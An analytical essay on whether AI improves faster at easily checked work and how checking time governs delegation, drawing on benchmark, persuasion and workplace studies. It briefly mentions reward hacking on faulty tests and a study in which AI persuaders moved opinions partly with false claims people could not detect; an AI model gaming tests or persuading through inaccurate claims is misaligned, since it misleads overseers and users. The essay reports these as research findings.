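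Working time is also a poor measure of how difficult some judgment tasks are. A consultant can spend the same two weeks writing a bad memo about Brazil as a good one, and an experienced researcher may take five minutes to choose a research direction that a novice wouldn't find in a year.

These problems mostly make AI judgment look slower to improve than it is. Faulty tests also allow reward hacking, which inflates scores on checkable work, so the measured gap between the two is probably too large. Human graders may narrow the gap by rewarding confident, polished writing, which models produce easily. None of this shows that the gap is an illusion, since METR's staff had good reason to want a useful evaluation and didn't get one.

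### What a fair comparison would need

METR's study of maintainers has the best existing design because it applied two standards to the same fixes, so only the way of judging differed. A comparison between coding and strategy can't use the same tasks for both, but it could keep the study's blind grading and human baseline. It would also need to score work on a scale instead of as pass or fail, and graders would have to regrade some old work each year to check whether their standards had shifted.

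Above all, comparing growth between two fields would take time. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's interval for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about one doubling. If researchers measured both fields at two dates, with independent errors of that size, the difference in growth between the fields would have a standard error of two doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months in one field and every six in the other, the gap grows by one doubling a year and would take four years to reach twice its standard error. Testing more models between the two dates would shorten the wait.

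Errors that change over time are worse, because they can look like a difference in growth. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR noted that curve-fitting choices matter more as models fail fewer of the available tasks.

Even if models improved faster on checkable tasks, that would not show that checking was the cause. Developers also spend more on training models to code, and the internet contains far more code than board-level strategy memos. Better evidence could come from fields that gain a checker on a known date. For example, when mathematicians translate one area's problems into Lean and leave a similar area in prose, researchers could compare how quickly models improve in each area before and after the translation.

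## Domains that do not fit the pattern, and why

Ease of checking doesn't fully explain how fast models learn, because they have learned some tasks slowly that are easy to check and others quickly that are hard to check. Agents have been slow to learn to use ordinary websites, although anyone can see whether an order went through. Models also became good at translating, making pictures and persuading people, skills that no program can reliably score.

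### Computer use

Computer use means operating software as a person does, by looking at a screen, clicking and typing. In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel asked in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* why AI had progressed so much more slowly at this than at coding and mathematics. Success seems just as easy to check, for example by seeing whether the agent ordered the right item from Etsy.

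Patel's main answer is that a task must also be "grindable", his word for having a replayable environment. A developer can give a thousand coding agents each a copy of a software project that lacks a feature. But a thousand agents can't practise checking out on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. Karpathy's conditions already implied this requirement. Patel adds that replayability matters so much because models learn very little from each attempt and need an enormous number of them.

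Developers can get round the problem by building clones of Gmail, Slack and other common applications, which they can reset at will. This currently takes a lot of labour, but Patel expects computer use to improve greatly once models can write accurate clones themselves. If so, the lead in coding would help computer use catch up, which would count against the fourth premise. But cloning only works for software. To learn how to win court cases, build a business or get a candidate elected, a model would have to act in the real world and wait months or years for the result.

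Patel mentions two other causes that would slow progress in computer use even if every website had a perfect clone. Pre-training includes far less high-quality multimodal data, such as images with text, than plain text. Video also quickly fills the context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once, because an hour of it takes up about a million tokens.

Computer-use scores have since risen. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model of that name scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model failed about a fifth fewer tasks and took roughly half the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists better computer use among the improvements in November's release. The September announcement also gives GPT-6 Astra 98% on the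 hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Percentages from different benchmarks aren't comparable, but the hardest tier of FrontierMath has almost no room left to show progress, unlike OSWorld 2.0.

### Visual perception

Models can easily practise answering questions about photographs, because a developer can show them the same picture thousands of times and a program can score the answer if it is a number or a colour. If computer use lacked only replayable practice, models should be excellent at these questions.

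*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and picture questions that most people can answer easily. Examples include counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols.

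The 73% doesn't show how often a model misreads an ordinary picture, because the exam overrepresents whatever earlier models were bad at. Kelly and colleagues based its categories on failures that people had shared on social media, and chose questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. This selection matters less for the finding about reasoning, which compares results on the same questions with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning doesn't help if the model missed the relevant visual detail, such as the steam on a mug.

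Other tests from the same autumn support the same conclusion. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 tasks about scientific images, along with tools for inspecting the images. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one point higher. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive visual puzzles by cause. Errors in perception accounted for 53% of the failures, not inferring something the picture only implied for 41%, and errors in abstract reasoning for 5%. When five or more models failed the same puzzle, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Since different companies trained these models, the shared failures suggest a gap in the data or methods the companies have in common.

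Perception isn't uniformly weak, however. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. *FlowBench* (2026) tested spatial judgments about scenes in which something moves. On questions that depended on a distance threshold, GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%, although the people and the models answered different sets of questions. People often answered as if nothing had moved.

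Practice that is easy to run and replay is therefore not enough to make a model reliable. Patel's point about scarce multimodal data explains the perception results better than his point about live websites. The scarcity of data probably also explains part of the lag in computer use, since an agent has to read a screen correctly before it can click in the right place.

### Learning from examples and ratings

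A sentence has many good translations, so no answer key can settle whether a new one is good. Translation systems instead learned to imitate text that people had already translated, such as the records of parliaments that publish in several languages. Training reduces the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the original sentence, $y_t$ is word number $t$ of the human translation, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to that word given the original and the earlier words of the translation. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the translator's words.

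A score that compares a machine translation with a human one is easy to compute automatically, but it measures resemblance rather than quality. Imitating human work is effective when good examples are plentiful. Few companies publish their board memos, and fewer also publish how the decisions turned out, so a model that imitates memos learns how they usually read but not which advice was right.

Image generators also learn from existing pictures, and developers then improve them with human ratings, like the 5 million votes used to train the learned verifier for images. Ratings are practical because a person needs only seconds to choose between two pictures. At ten seconds each, 5 million votes take about 14,000 hours. The same number of votes on pairs of strategy memos, at half an hour each, would take 2.5 million hours, and the voters still wouldn't know which advice was better. Images therefore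 fit the pattern only if it includes quick checks by people as well as automatic ones.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is a harder exception to explain, because measuring whether an argument changed someone's mind takes a whole conversation with a real person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The AI persuaders were general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, prompted with a strategy to follow.

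In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to a chat about a neutral topic, and how many points further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Points of opinion change | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
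| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

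Most of AI's lead seems to come from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted models still did as well as some of the best debaters in the world, at a skill that has no automatic checker.

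Across the groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, because the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much they felt the other side had made things up. Human ratings are therefore a risky substitute for a checker, since a developer who rewarded a model for convincing such people would risk teaching it to make more claims instead of more accurate ones.

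In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. AI was therefore very good at producing changes that can be measured within minutes, but neither AI nor humans produced much lasting persuasion, which takes months to measure.

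The experiments don't show where the models got this ability. They may have learned it from the arguments in their pre-training text, from user ratings, or from training on other tasks.

### Carry-over from checkable work

Carry-over, in which training on one kind of task improves performance on another, matters most for the fourth premise. If it is strong enough, judgment-heavy work doesn't need its own checker. Patel says the laboratories are mainly betting that practice on millions of verifiable tasks will give models a general ability to make progress on open-ended problems despite errors and ambiguity.

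A controlled experiment can test whether training on mathematics or code helps a model in other domains by comparing a copy that had this training with one that did not. The results so far are mixed, both in the experiments cited by *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* and in DeepSeek's first round of reinforcement learning for R1.

One explanation is that training carries over only to the parts of a task that use the trained skill. Suppose a visual puzzle requires a model to see the picture correctly, with probability $p$, and then to reason correctly about it, with probability $r$. If either mistake is fatal, the chance of success is

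$$S = p \times r$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $r = 0.8$, the model solves 56% of puzzles. If practice on mathematics raises $r$ to 0.99, it solves 69%, and further such practice adds almost nothing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* seems to be an example, since abstract reasoning caused so few of the failures. In the memo about Brazil, better mathematics should improve the sales forecast but not the judgment of whether a local partner is trustworthy.

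Patel doubts that carry-over is strong enough, partly because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. If skill doesn't even transfer from short tasks to long ones, Patel asks, how could office tasks teach a model to build a company from scratch? He concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark, and it is weak evidence, because a model can handle long inputs badly for technical reasons that have little to do with whether its skills transfer.

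### One curve or two

Anthropic and the philosopher Toby Ord disagreed in June 2026 about whether hard-to-check skills are falling behind. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones like code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". Ord replied that tasks nobody can check follow a lower curve.

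Both could be right, because models can be weaker in one domain and still improve just as fast there. Models improved on METR's judgment tasks but remained weak, which is consistent with either a constant gap or a widening one.

Anthropic's evidence of progress on skills that are hard to verify is weaker than its wording suggests. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, but another copy of Claude judged the sessions. "Open-ended" also meant only that the engineer wasn't sure in advance what the answer would look like, and such an answer can still be easy to check. In Anthropic's example, Claude found an obscure debugging setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Finding it would have taken a person two or three days, but confirming that the crashes had stopped was easy.

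A separate test comes closer to measuring judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A copy of Claude that could see how each session ended preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. These figures show improvement, but they don't show that the model has better judgment than a researcher, because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong.

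Odds give a rough way to compare the two trends. The odds of success on open-ended coding tasks rose ninefold in six months, from 26:74 to 76:24. The odds of choosing a better next step than the researcher rose 1.7-fold in about five months. The tests are too different to prove that judgment improves more slowly, but the two trends don't obviously follow the same curve. Anthropic writes that large gaps remain when Claude must choose goals.

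Anthropic's better argument is that models used to fail at explaining jokes and at working out what other people believe, then became good at both, and that "research taste" may follow the same path. Neither skill had an obvious automatic checker, so they are real precedents, but people have written far more about jokes than about how to choose a research programme.

### How much of code's lead comes from money and data

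Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, gives a rough formula for where models are unusually strong:

$$\text{capability spike} \approx \text{verifiability} \times \text{training attention} \times \text{data coverage} \times \text{economic value}$$

An AI model wrote this summary of Karpathy's talk, which he published alongside an edited transcript. The transcript has only his looser version, "verifiable" plus "labs care". The multiplication signs shouldn't be taken literally, since a skill with no automatic checker would then never improve, yet persuasion has no such checker and did improve. The formula also partly counts the same thing twice. Economic value works largely by increasing training attention, because laboratories build more practice environments for work that pays.

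Karpathy's best example is chess, which models became much better at between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He attributes much of the improvement to a decision by someone at OpenAI to add a lot of chess data to pre-training, though some people took it as a sign of general progress. Chess games were just as easy to check before the change as after it, so ease of checking can't explain the improvement.

These causes are hard to separate by comparing whole fields. Rodriguez (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Good Environment*, points out that mathematics, code and board games have all the properties that help AI training, while computer use, robotics and open-ended office work have only one or two. Checkable fields also attract more money. Rodriguez describes start-ups that sell training environments and command billion-dollar budgets, and an environment is easiest to build where a program can score the result.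 Some of the spending on code is therefore an effect of its checkability, not a separate explanation for its progress. Commercial demand alone can't explain the fast progress in contest mathematics, since few customers pay for solutions to contest problems.

Narrower comparisons, in which some of the causes stay roughly the same, are more useful:

| Comparison | Roughly the same | Different | Result |
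|---|---|---|---|
| Chess in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Ease of checking | Amount of chess data | GPT-4 was much better |
| Coding and computer use | Ease of checking the result, commercial value | Replayable practice, pre-training data | Computer use lagged |
| Mathematics and optimization records | Existence of a cheap check for many tasks | Probably the attention of AI developers | Mathematics sped up and optimization didn't visibly do so |
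| Code that works and code that is easy to maintain | Data, customers and spending | Whether tests can score the quality | Models were better at making code work |

The last comparison, from METR's study of maintainers, is the best evidence that checkability has an effect of its own. Karpathy similarly complains that code written by models often works but is bloated, repetitive and brittle. He repeatedly asked a model to simplify microGPT, his deliberately tiny program for training a language model, and it couldn't. He suspects that training doesn't reward elegance, or doesn't reward it well enough, but he sees no fundamental obstacle to fixing this.

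The gap may also be closing. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed. If that is right, the lack of a checker delayed improvement in code quality by months, in a field with abundant data and heavy spending. Strategy advice has neither a checker nor much data, so it could take far longer to catch up.

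## When checking costs make delegation worthwhile

The second premise is that people delegate work sooner when the result is easy to check. A short calculation shows when that is true and what happens when checking is hard.

### The longest check worth doing

Suppose a task takes a person time $W$ to do by hand. Instructing an agent takes $a$, checking its work takes $v$, and the work is right with probability $p$. Assume for now that the check is perfect and that the person redoes the whole task correctly whenever the agent fails. Delegating then costs $a + v$ every time, plus $W$ in the cases where the agent fails, so it saves time on average when

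$$a + v + (1-p)W < W$$

Rearranging gives the longest check that is worth doing:

$$v < pW - a$$

If a bug takes an hour to fix by hand and five minutes to explain, and the agent is right 70% of the time, delegating saves time on average only when the check takes less than $0.7 \times 60 - 5 = 37$ minutes. With a 10-minute check, delegating takes an average of 33 minutes, which saves 27. With the same agent and a 45-minute check, it takes an average of 68 minutes, which is longer than fixing the bug by hand.

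If the agent is right 90% of the time, the limit rises to 49 minutes, so delegating saves time even with the 45-minute check, though only four minutes. A better model can therefore make up for slow checking, but only to a point, because a perfect agent would raise the limit to just 55 minutes. Someone who needs an hour to check an hour's work can't save time by delegating it, however good the model is, unless they check less thoroughly.

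After a failure, the programmer could also ask the agent to try again until it succeeds. If attempts succeed independently and each needs the same instructions and check, the average time is $(a+v)/p$, or 21 minutes with the 10-minute check instead of 33. But the condition for this to save time, $(a+v)/p < W$, is the same inequality rearranged, so retrying saves more time on tasks that were already worth delegating but doesn't make any others worth delegating. An agent that has failed once is probably more likely to fail again, which makes the savings smaller.

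On short tasks, writing the instructions takes most of the time that delegation would save. Tomašev and colleagues call the point below which delegation isn't worth the overhead a "complexity floor", and a five-minute task that takes five minutes to explain is below it. On long tasks, the agent fails more often. The next table uses METR's success curve for a model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6, and assumes every task takes five minutes to explain.

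| Time by hand | Chance of success | Longest worthwhile check | Check as a share of time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95% | 9 minutes | 62% |
| 1 hour | 86% | 46 minutes | 77% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 3 hours 55 minutes | 49% |
| 32 hours | 23% | 7 hours 19 minutes | 23% |

An agent that fails half the time is still worth using on an eight-hour task if a test suite can judge the result in minutes. If a person has to read and understand everything the agent did, checking may take longer than the four hours the agent saves on average. The table overstates the benefit of delegating the longest tasks because it assumes five minutes of explanation, and a week's work usually takes longer to explain.

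### Missed errors and the option of not checking

Real checks miss mistakes. Let $f$ be the share of wrong results that the check accepts, and $L$ the loss from each of them, measured in minutes like everything else. The limit becomes

$$v < pW - a - (1-p)f(L - W)$$

The new term is the average loss from missed errors, minus the time the person saves by not redoing that work. If the check misses a fifth of wrong results and each takes ten hours to fix, the limit for the 70% agent falls from 37 minutes to less than five, so the 10-minute check is no longer worthwhile. It is still worthwhile for the 90% agent, whose limit is 38 minutes.

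When checks can miss errors, a person may also consider not checking at all. Unchecked delegation takes $a + (1-p)L$ on average, including losses. The following table compares the options in average minutes, also including losses, when each missed error causes a loss of five hours and either check misses a fifth of wrong results.

| Chance the agent is right | By hand | Delegate with a 10-minute check | Delegate with a 45-minute check | Delegate without checking |
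|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 69 | 104 | 155 |
| 70% | 60 | 47 | 82 | 95 |
| 90% | 60 | 26 | 61 | 35 |
| 98% | 60 | 17 | 52 | 11 |

Someone with the 10-minute check should start delegating when the agent is right about 58% of the time, and stop checking at about 95%. Someone with the 45-minute check should work by hand until the agent is right about 82% of the time, then delegate without checking.

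The second premise is right that time-consuming checking delays delegation, but it is incomplete. Once models are good enough, people delegate the hard-to-check work too, and they have less reason to check it. The length of the delay depends heavily on how much time a missed error wastes. If it wastes 100 hours instead of five, unchecked delegation doesn't beat working by hand until the agent is right more than 99% of the time.

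All of this assumes that people know $p$. A programmer with good tests can estimate it by counting how many of the last 50 fixes passed. A company that buys advice on entering Brazil can't, because it would first have to find out which of the last 50 memos were right. This is a second disadvantage of work that is hard to check, since the recipient may not notice when the model becomes good enough to trust, or may wrongly think it already is.

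### A model in which workers switch abruptly

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, work out a more general version of this choice. Their worker picks two numbers between 0 and 1: $d$, the probability of delegating the task, and $s$, the effort spent checking if they do. The worker alone succeeds with probability $p_w$ and the AI with probability $p_a$. Checking with effort $s$ catches an AI error with probability $\phi(s)$, and the worker then redoes the task. The overall chance of success is

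$$(1-d)\,p_w + d\,p_a + d\,(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w$$

The three terms cover work done by hand, AI work that was right the first time, and AI errors that the worker caught and corrected. The expected effort is

$$(1-d)\,C_w + d\,\big(C_a + C_v(s) + (1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,C_w\big)$$

where $C_w$, $C_a$ and $C_v(s)$ are the costs of doing the task by hand, doing it by AI and checking it. The worker gains $b_W$ from a success, loses $\ell_W$ from a failure and subtracts the effort. If both the worker and the check are perfect, the condition for delegating reduces to the simple inequality, with $C_a$ in place of the time spent on instructions.

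Workers differ in how fast they do the task and how reliably they catch errors. Depending on these abilities, the best choice is to work by hand, delegate and check, or delegate without checking. Because the worker's payoff is a straight-line function of $d$, the share of work delegated, the best value of $d$ is almost always 0 or 1. A tiny change in the worker's ability or in the AI can therefore switch a worker from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

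The employer's payoff has the same form, but with larger stakes and less weight on the worker's effort. In the default settings, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12 and counts only 30% of the worker's effort. At full effort, a poor checker catches 17% of the AI's errors and a good one catches 67%. These settings give the following results for three workers.

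| | Poor checker, effort by hand 1.5 | Poor checker, effort by hand 1.3 | Good checker, effort by hand 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's payoff by hand | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| Worker's best payoff from delegating | 3.10 | 3.10 | 4.24 |
| Worker's choice | Delegate without checking | Work by hand | Delegate and check |
| Employer's payoff before AI | 7.05 | 7.11 | 7.05 |
| Employer's payoff with AI | 4.90 | 7.11 | 8.68 |

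The first two workers are nearly identical, but the first delegates everything and the second delegates nothing. When the first worker delegates, the worker gains 0.10 and the employer loses 2.15, because the worker gets the full benefit of the saved effort but bears only part of the loss from extra failures. When the good checker delegates, both the worker and the employer are better off.

A better AI can make the employer worse off. If its success rate rises from 65% to 66%, the second worker also starts to delegate without checking, and the employer's payoff drops from 7.11 to 5.16. The employer isn't better off with this worker until the AI's success rate exceeds 73.5%. Huang and colleagues find that workers who overestimate the AI delegate too much in even more cases. If the employer can observe checking, paying workers for it leads more of them to check.

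The abrupt switches depend partly on a simplifying assumption. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster the more a worker delegates, some workers delegate only part of the time and the change becomes smoother. People in a large workforce would also switch at different times, so total delegation could rise gradually even if each person switched abruptly.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases, where success meant matching the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases alone and the AI in 36.8%. With the AI's output, the clinician succeeded in 39.5% and took about two-thirds as long as when working alone. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors and should work alone. Under the model, one would expect this pattern from a poor checker, but the clinician with AI succeeded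 in only one more case than the AI alone. They present the example as a way to fit the model to data, not as a test of the model.

### Making work checkable before handing it over

The calculations so far treat checking time as fixed, but people can often reduce it by changing what they delegate. Tomašev and colleagues build their framework around this idea, which they call "contract-first decomposition". Before delegating a task, the person or agent in charge decides how to verify the result. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, they keep splitting the task until each part matches an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof.

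Splitting a task also reduces the time lost to failures. Suppose the hour-long bug fix consists of six equal parts, each right 94% of the time, so that the whole fix still has a 70% chance of being right. If the programmer can check each part separately and redo only those that fail, the expected time spent on rework falls from 18 minutes to about three and a half. The limit on total checking time then rises from 37 minutes to more than 51.

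However, parts that work separately may not work together. The SpecBench database, for example, handled each type of query alone but failed on combinations. Some tasks also include a part that nobody can split further. A company could have an agent collect Brazilian tariff rates and competitors' prices, and check each figure against its source, but somebody would still have to judge whether to enter the market.

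When the recipient can't check the result, the framework offers substitutes. A third party can audit the work, or several agents can judge it independently, with a reward for those who agree with the majority. The agent's side can also put up money in advance. The recipient then accepts the work by default but can challenge it within a set period, and if they do, a panel decides who gets the money. These arrangements add costs, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that poorer users will end up with unverified work. The arrangements also don't fit every task. For the Brazil memo, the challenge period would have to last about three years.

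Tomašev and colleagues propose the framework but don't test it. Its treatment of reversibility corresponds to $L$ in the inequality, which is smaller when a mistake can be undone. If an automated check fails on reversible work, the system may reassign the task, but if the work is irreversible and important, the system has to stop or call a person.

### Where agents work today

If people delegate sooner when work is easy to check, agents should do much of their work in software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) that customers' agents made through the company's public programming interface. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. No other field, including finance, sales and customer service, made up more than a few percent.

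That overstates software's share of tasks, because coding agents take many small steps. If a typical coding task used 50 calls and a typical task elsewhere used five, coding could make up half of all calls but only 9% of tasks. The data also cover a single company whose models are popular with programmers.

Anthropic suggests that software leads partly because people can run code and see whether it works, and that adoption in law, medicine and finance may be slower because checking takes more effort there. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it does show that experienced users check differently from new ones. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for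 new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving every step, which takes less time per action. Anthropic notes that this may be harder where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

The longest 0.1% of turns also grew, from under 25 minutes of uninterrupted work in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, though the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds. Growth stayed smooth when new models came out, so a rising $p$ probably wasn't the only cause.

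People don't hand over every part of a task, even in software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Tests can settle many questions about how to do a task but few about what to do. That may explain the split, but users may also keep the planning simply because they know what they want.

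Among the same sessions, the share devoted to writing documents or analysing data doubled from about 10% to 20%, while the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, so use of the tool spread towards work that tests cover less well. Each prompt led to about 12 actions by the agent when users showed expertise in the task and five when they were novices. Hard evidence, such as passing tests, confirmed success in 15% of novices' sessions and in 28% to 33% of sessions by users with at least intermediate expertise. These results fit Huang and colleagues' claim that people who are good at checking gain most from AI, although experts also give better instructions. A model classified both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so some of the link between them may come from the method.

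General AI use shows a weaker pattern. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in early May 39.7% of businesses in the information sector, which includes software publishers, used AI, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance, about 14% in retail and 19.8% overall. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by December the rate was 25.0% overall and above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

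Finance ranks high even though much of its work is hard to check, and the purposes for which businesses use AI fit the premise even less well. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) surveyed US businesses from November 2025 to February 2026. Among those that used AI, 52% used it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and business development and 41% for information technology. The most common task for workers was writing or editing, at 85%. If ease of checking alone determined how businesses use AI, strategy would not rank above information technology.

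But most of this use is probably help rather than delegation, since two-thirds of the firms used AI only to augment tasks that people still did. A manager who asks for ten objections to a plan can discard the eight bad ones in a minute, so the model doesn't need to be right about the plan. Many small firms also have little or no information technology work, whereas nearly all need customers. The survey is compatible with the second premise if it is only about delegation, but is evidence against any broader version.

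### Other reasons for software's lead

Easy checking is one of several advantages software has. Programmers built the first agents and were the first to use them at scale, so the tools suit their work and they have had the most practice. Their work is also digital, so an agent can read the files, run the program and change the code without having to handle physical objects or attend meetings. Programmers often write down what they want before starting, in bug reports and feature requests, which reduces the time $a$ it takes to instruct an agent.

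Mistakes in code are also easy to undo. Developers keep earlier versions of their files and can usually restore one in seconds, at least until the software reaches customers. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible. People may be keeping agents away from irreversible work, but the figure would be low anyway, because most of an agent's steps are actions like reading a file or editing a draft.

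Software therefore does well on nearly every term in the inequality. Models are good at it, instructions are often half written, checks are quick and many errors are easy to reverse. Because these advantages occur together, software's share of agent work can't be used to measure how much the checks contribute. A field with the other advantages but no tests would be a better comparison. Contracts come close, since drafts are digital and nobody is bound until they sign, but a lawyer has to read them. Anthropic lists legal work among the fastest-growing occupations outside software in its Claude Code data, but its example is a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts, so the lawyer is delegating coding.

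## How long people take to check AI work

The decision to delegate depends on how long the result takes to check, but few researchers have timed checking directly. Those who report a ratio of checking time to production time don't all define production the same way.

### Three ratios from one measurement

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of office work from 44 occupations. On its 220 public tasks, experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a deliverable. Professionals estimated that each task takes 404 minutes on average by hand, and GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes. The benchmark has no figure for how long it takes a person to write the instructions, so the table assumes 20 minutes.

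| Checking time divided by | Minutes | Ratio | What the ratio is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's running time | 4.5 | 24 | Predicting how fast unchecked work piles up |
| The time to do the task by hand | 404 | 0.27 | Deciding whether to delegate |
| The time to instruct the model | 20 (assumed) | 5.5 | Planning the person's own day |

The claim that AI work takes longer to check than to produce is true only by the first ratio. A chip that runs the model twice as fast would double that ratio from 24 to 48, even if checking took just as long. The ratio still matters to a manager because, in an eight-hour day, GPT-5 could produce more than 100 of these deliverables and one expert could check four.

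The second ratio is the most useful for delegation, but its denominator, the time a person would need to do the work, gets harder to measure as people stop doing the work by hand. Epoch AI, for example, has three AI models estimate how long an engineer would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex software. If an estimate is double the true time, the ratio will be half its true value and will understate the burden of checking.

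### What review does to a ninetyfold speedup

Without review, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts. To include review, Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time as for the hour-long bug fix, with a full redo after each failure. They take the chance of success to be the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's, which was 39% for GPT-5. Running the model, reviewing its work and redoing the failures then takes an average of $4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 = 360$ minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. If the expert instead keeps resampling until a result passes, the average falls to $(4.5 + 109)/0.39 = 291$ minutes.

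| Model | Preferred to the human's work | Speedup without review | One try, then redo by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The weakest model had the largest speedup before review and made the expert slower after it, because most of the reviews ended in rejection.

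The calculation probably understates the savings by having the expert redo everything that graders didn't prefer to the human version. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they most often rated it "acceptable but subpar" and called about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only that 29%, the speedup would be about 2.2. But the calculation also overstates the savings by leaving out the time spent writing instructions, and 44 minutes of that would cancel GPT-5's entire single-try saving. Grading is also only a stand-in for a client's review, because the graders were comparing two or more deliverables and didn't face the consequences of their choice.

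Review time limits how much better models can speed up experts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that if every output gets a 109-minute review, even an instant and flawless model makes the expert at most $404/109 = 3.7$ times as fast. People would have to check faster or check less to exceed that.

### Watching programmers work

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects they knew well. The trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they took 19% longer. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%.

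Surveys of time saved need caution because people who misjudge whether AI sped them up or slowed them down are unlikely to know how many minutes they spent checking its work. In a May survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier result, gave the lowest estimates of added value.

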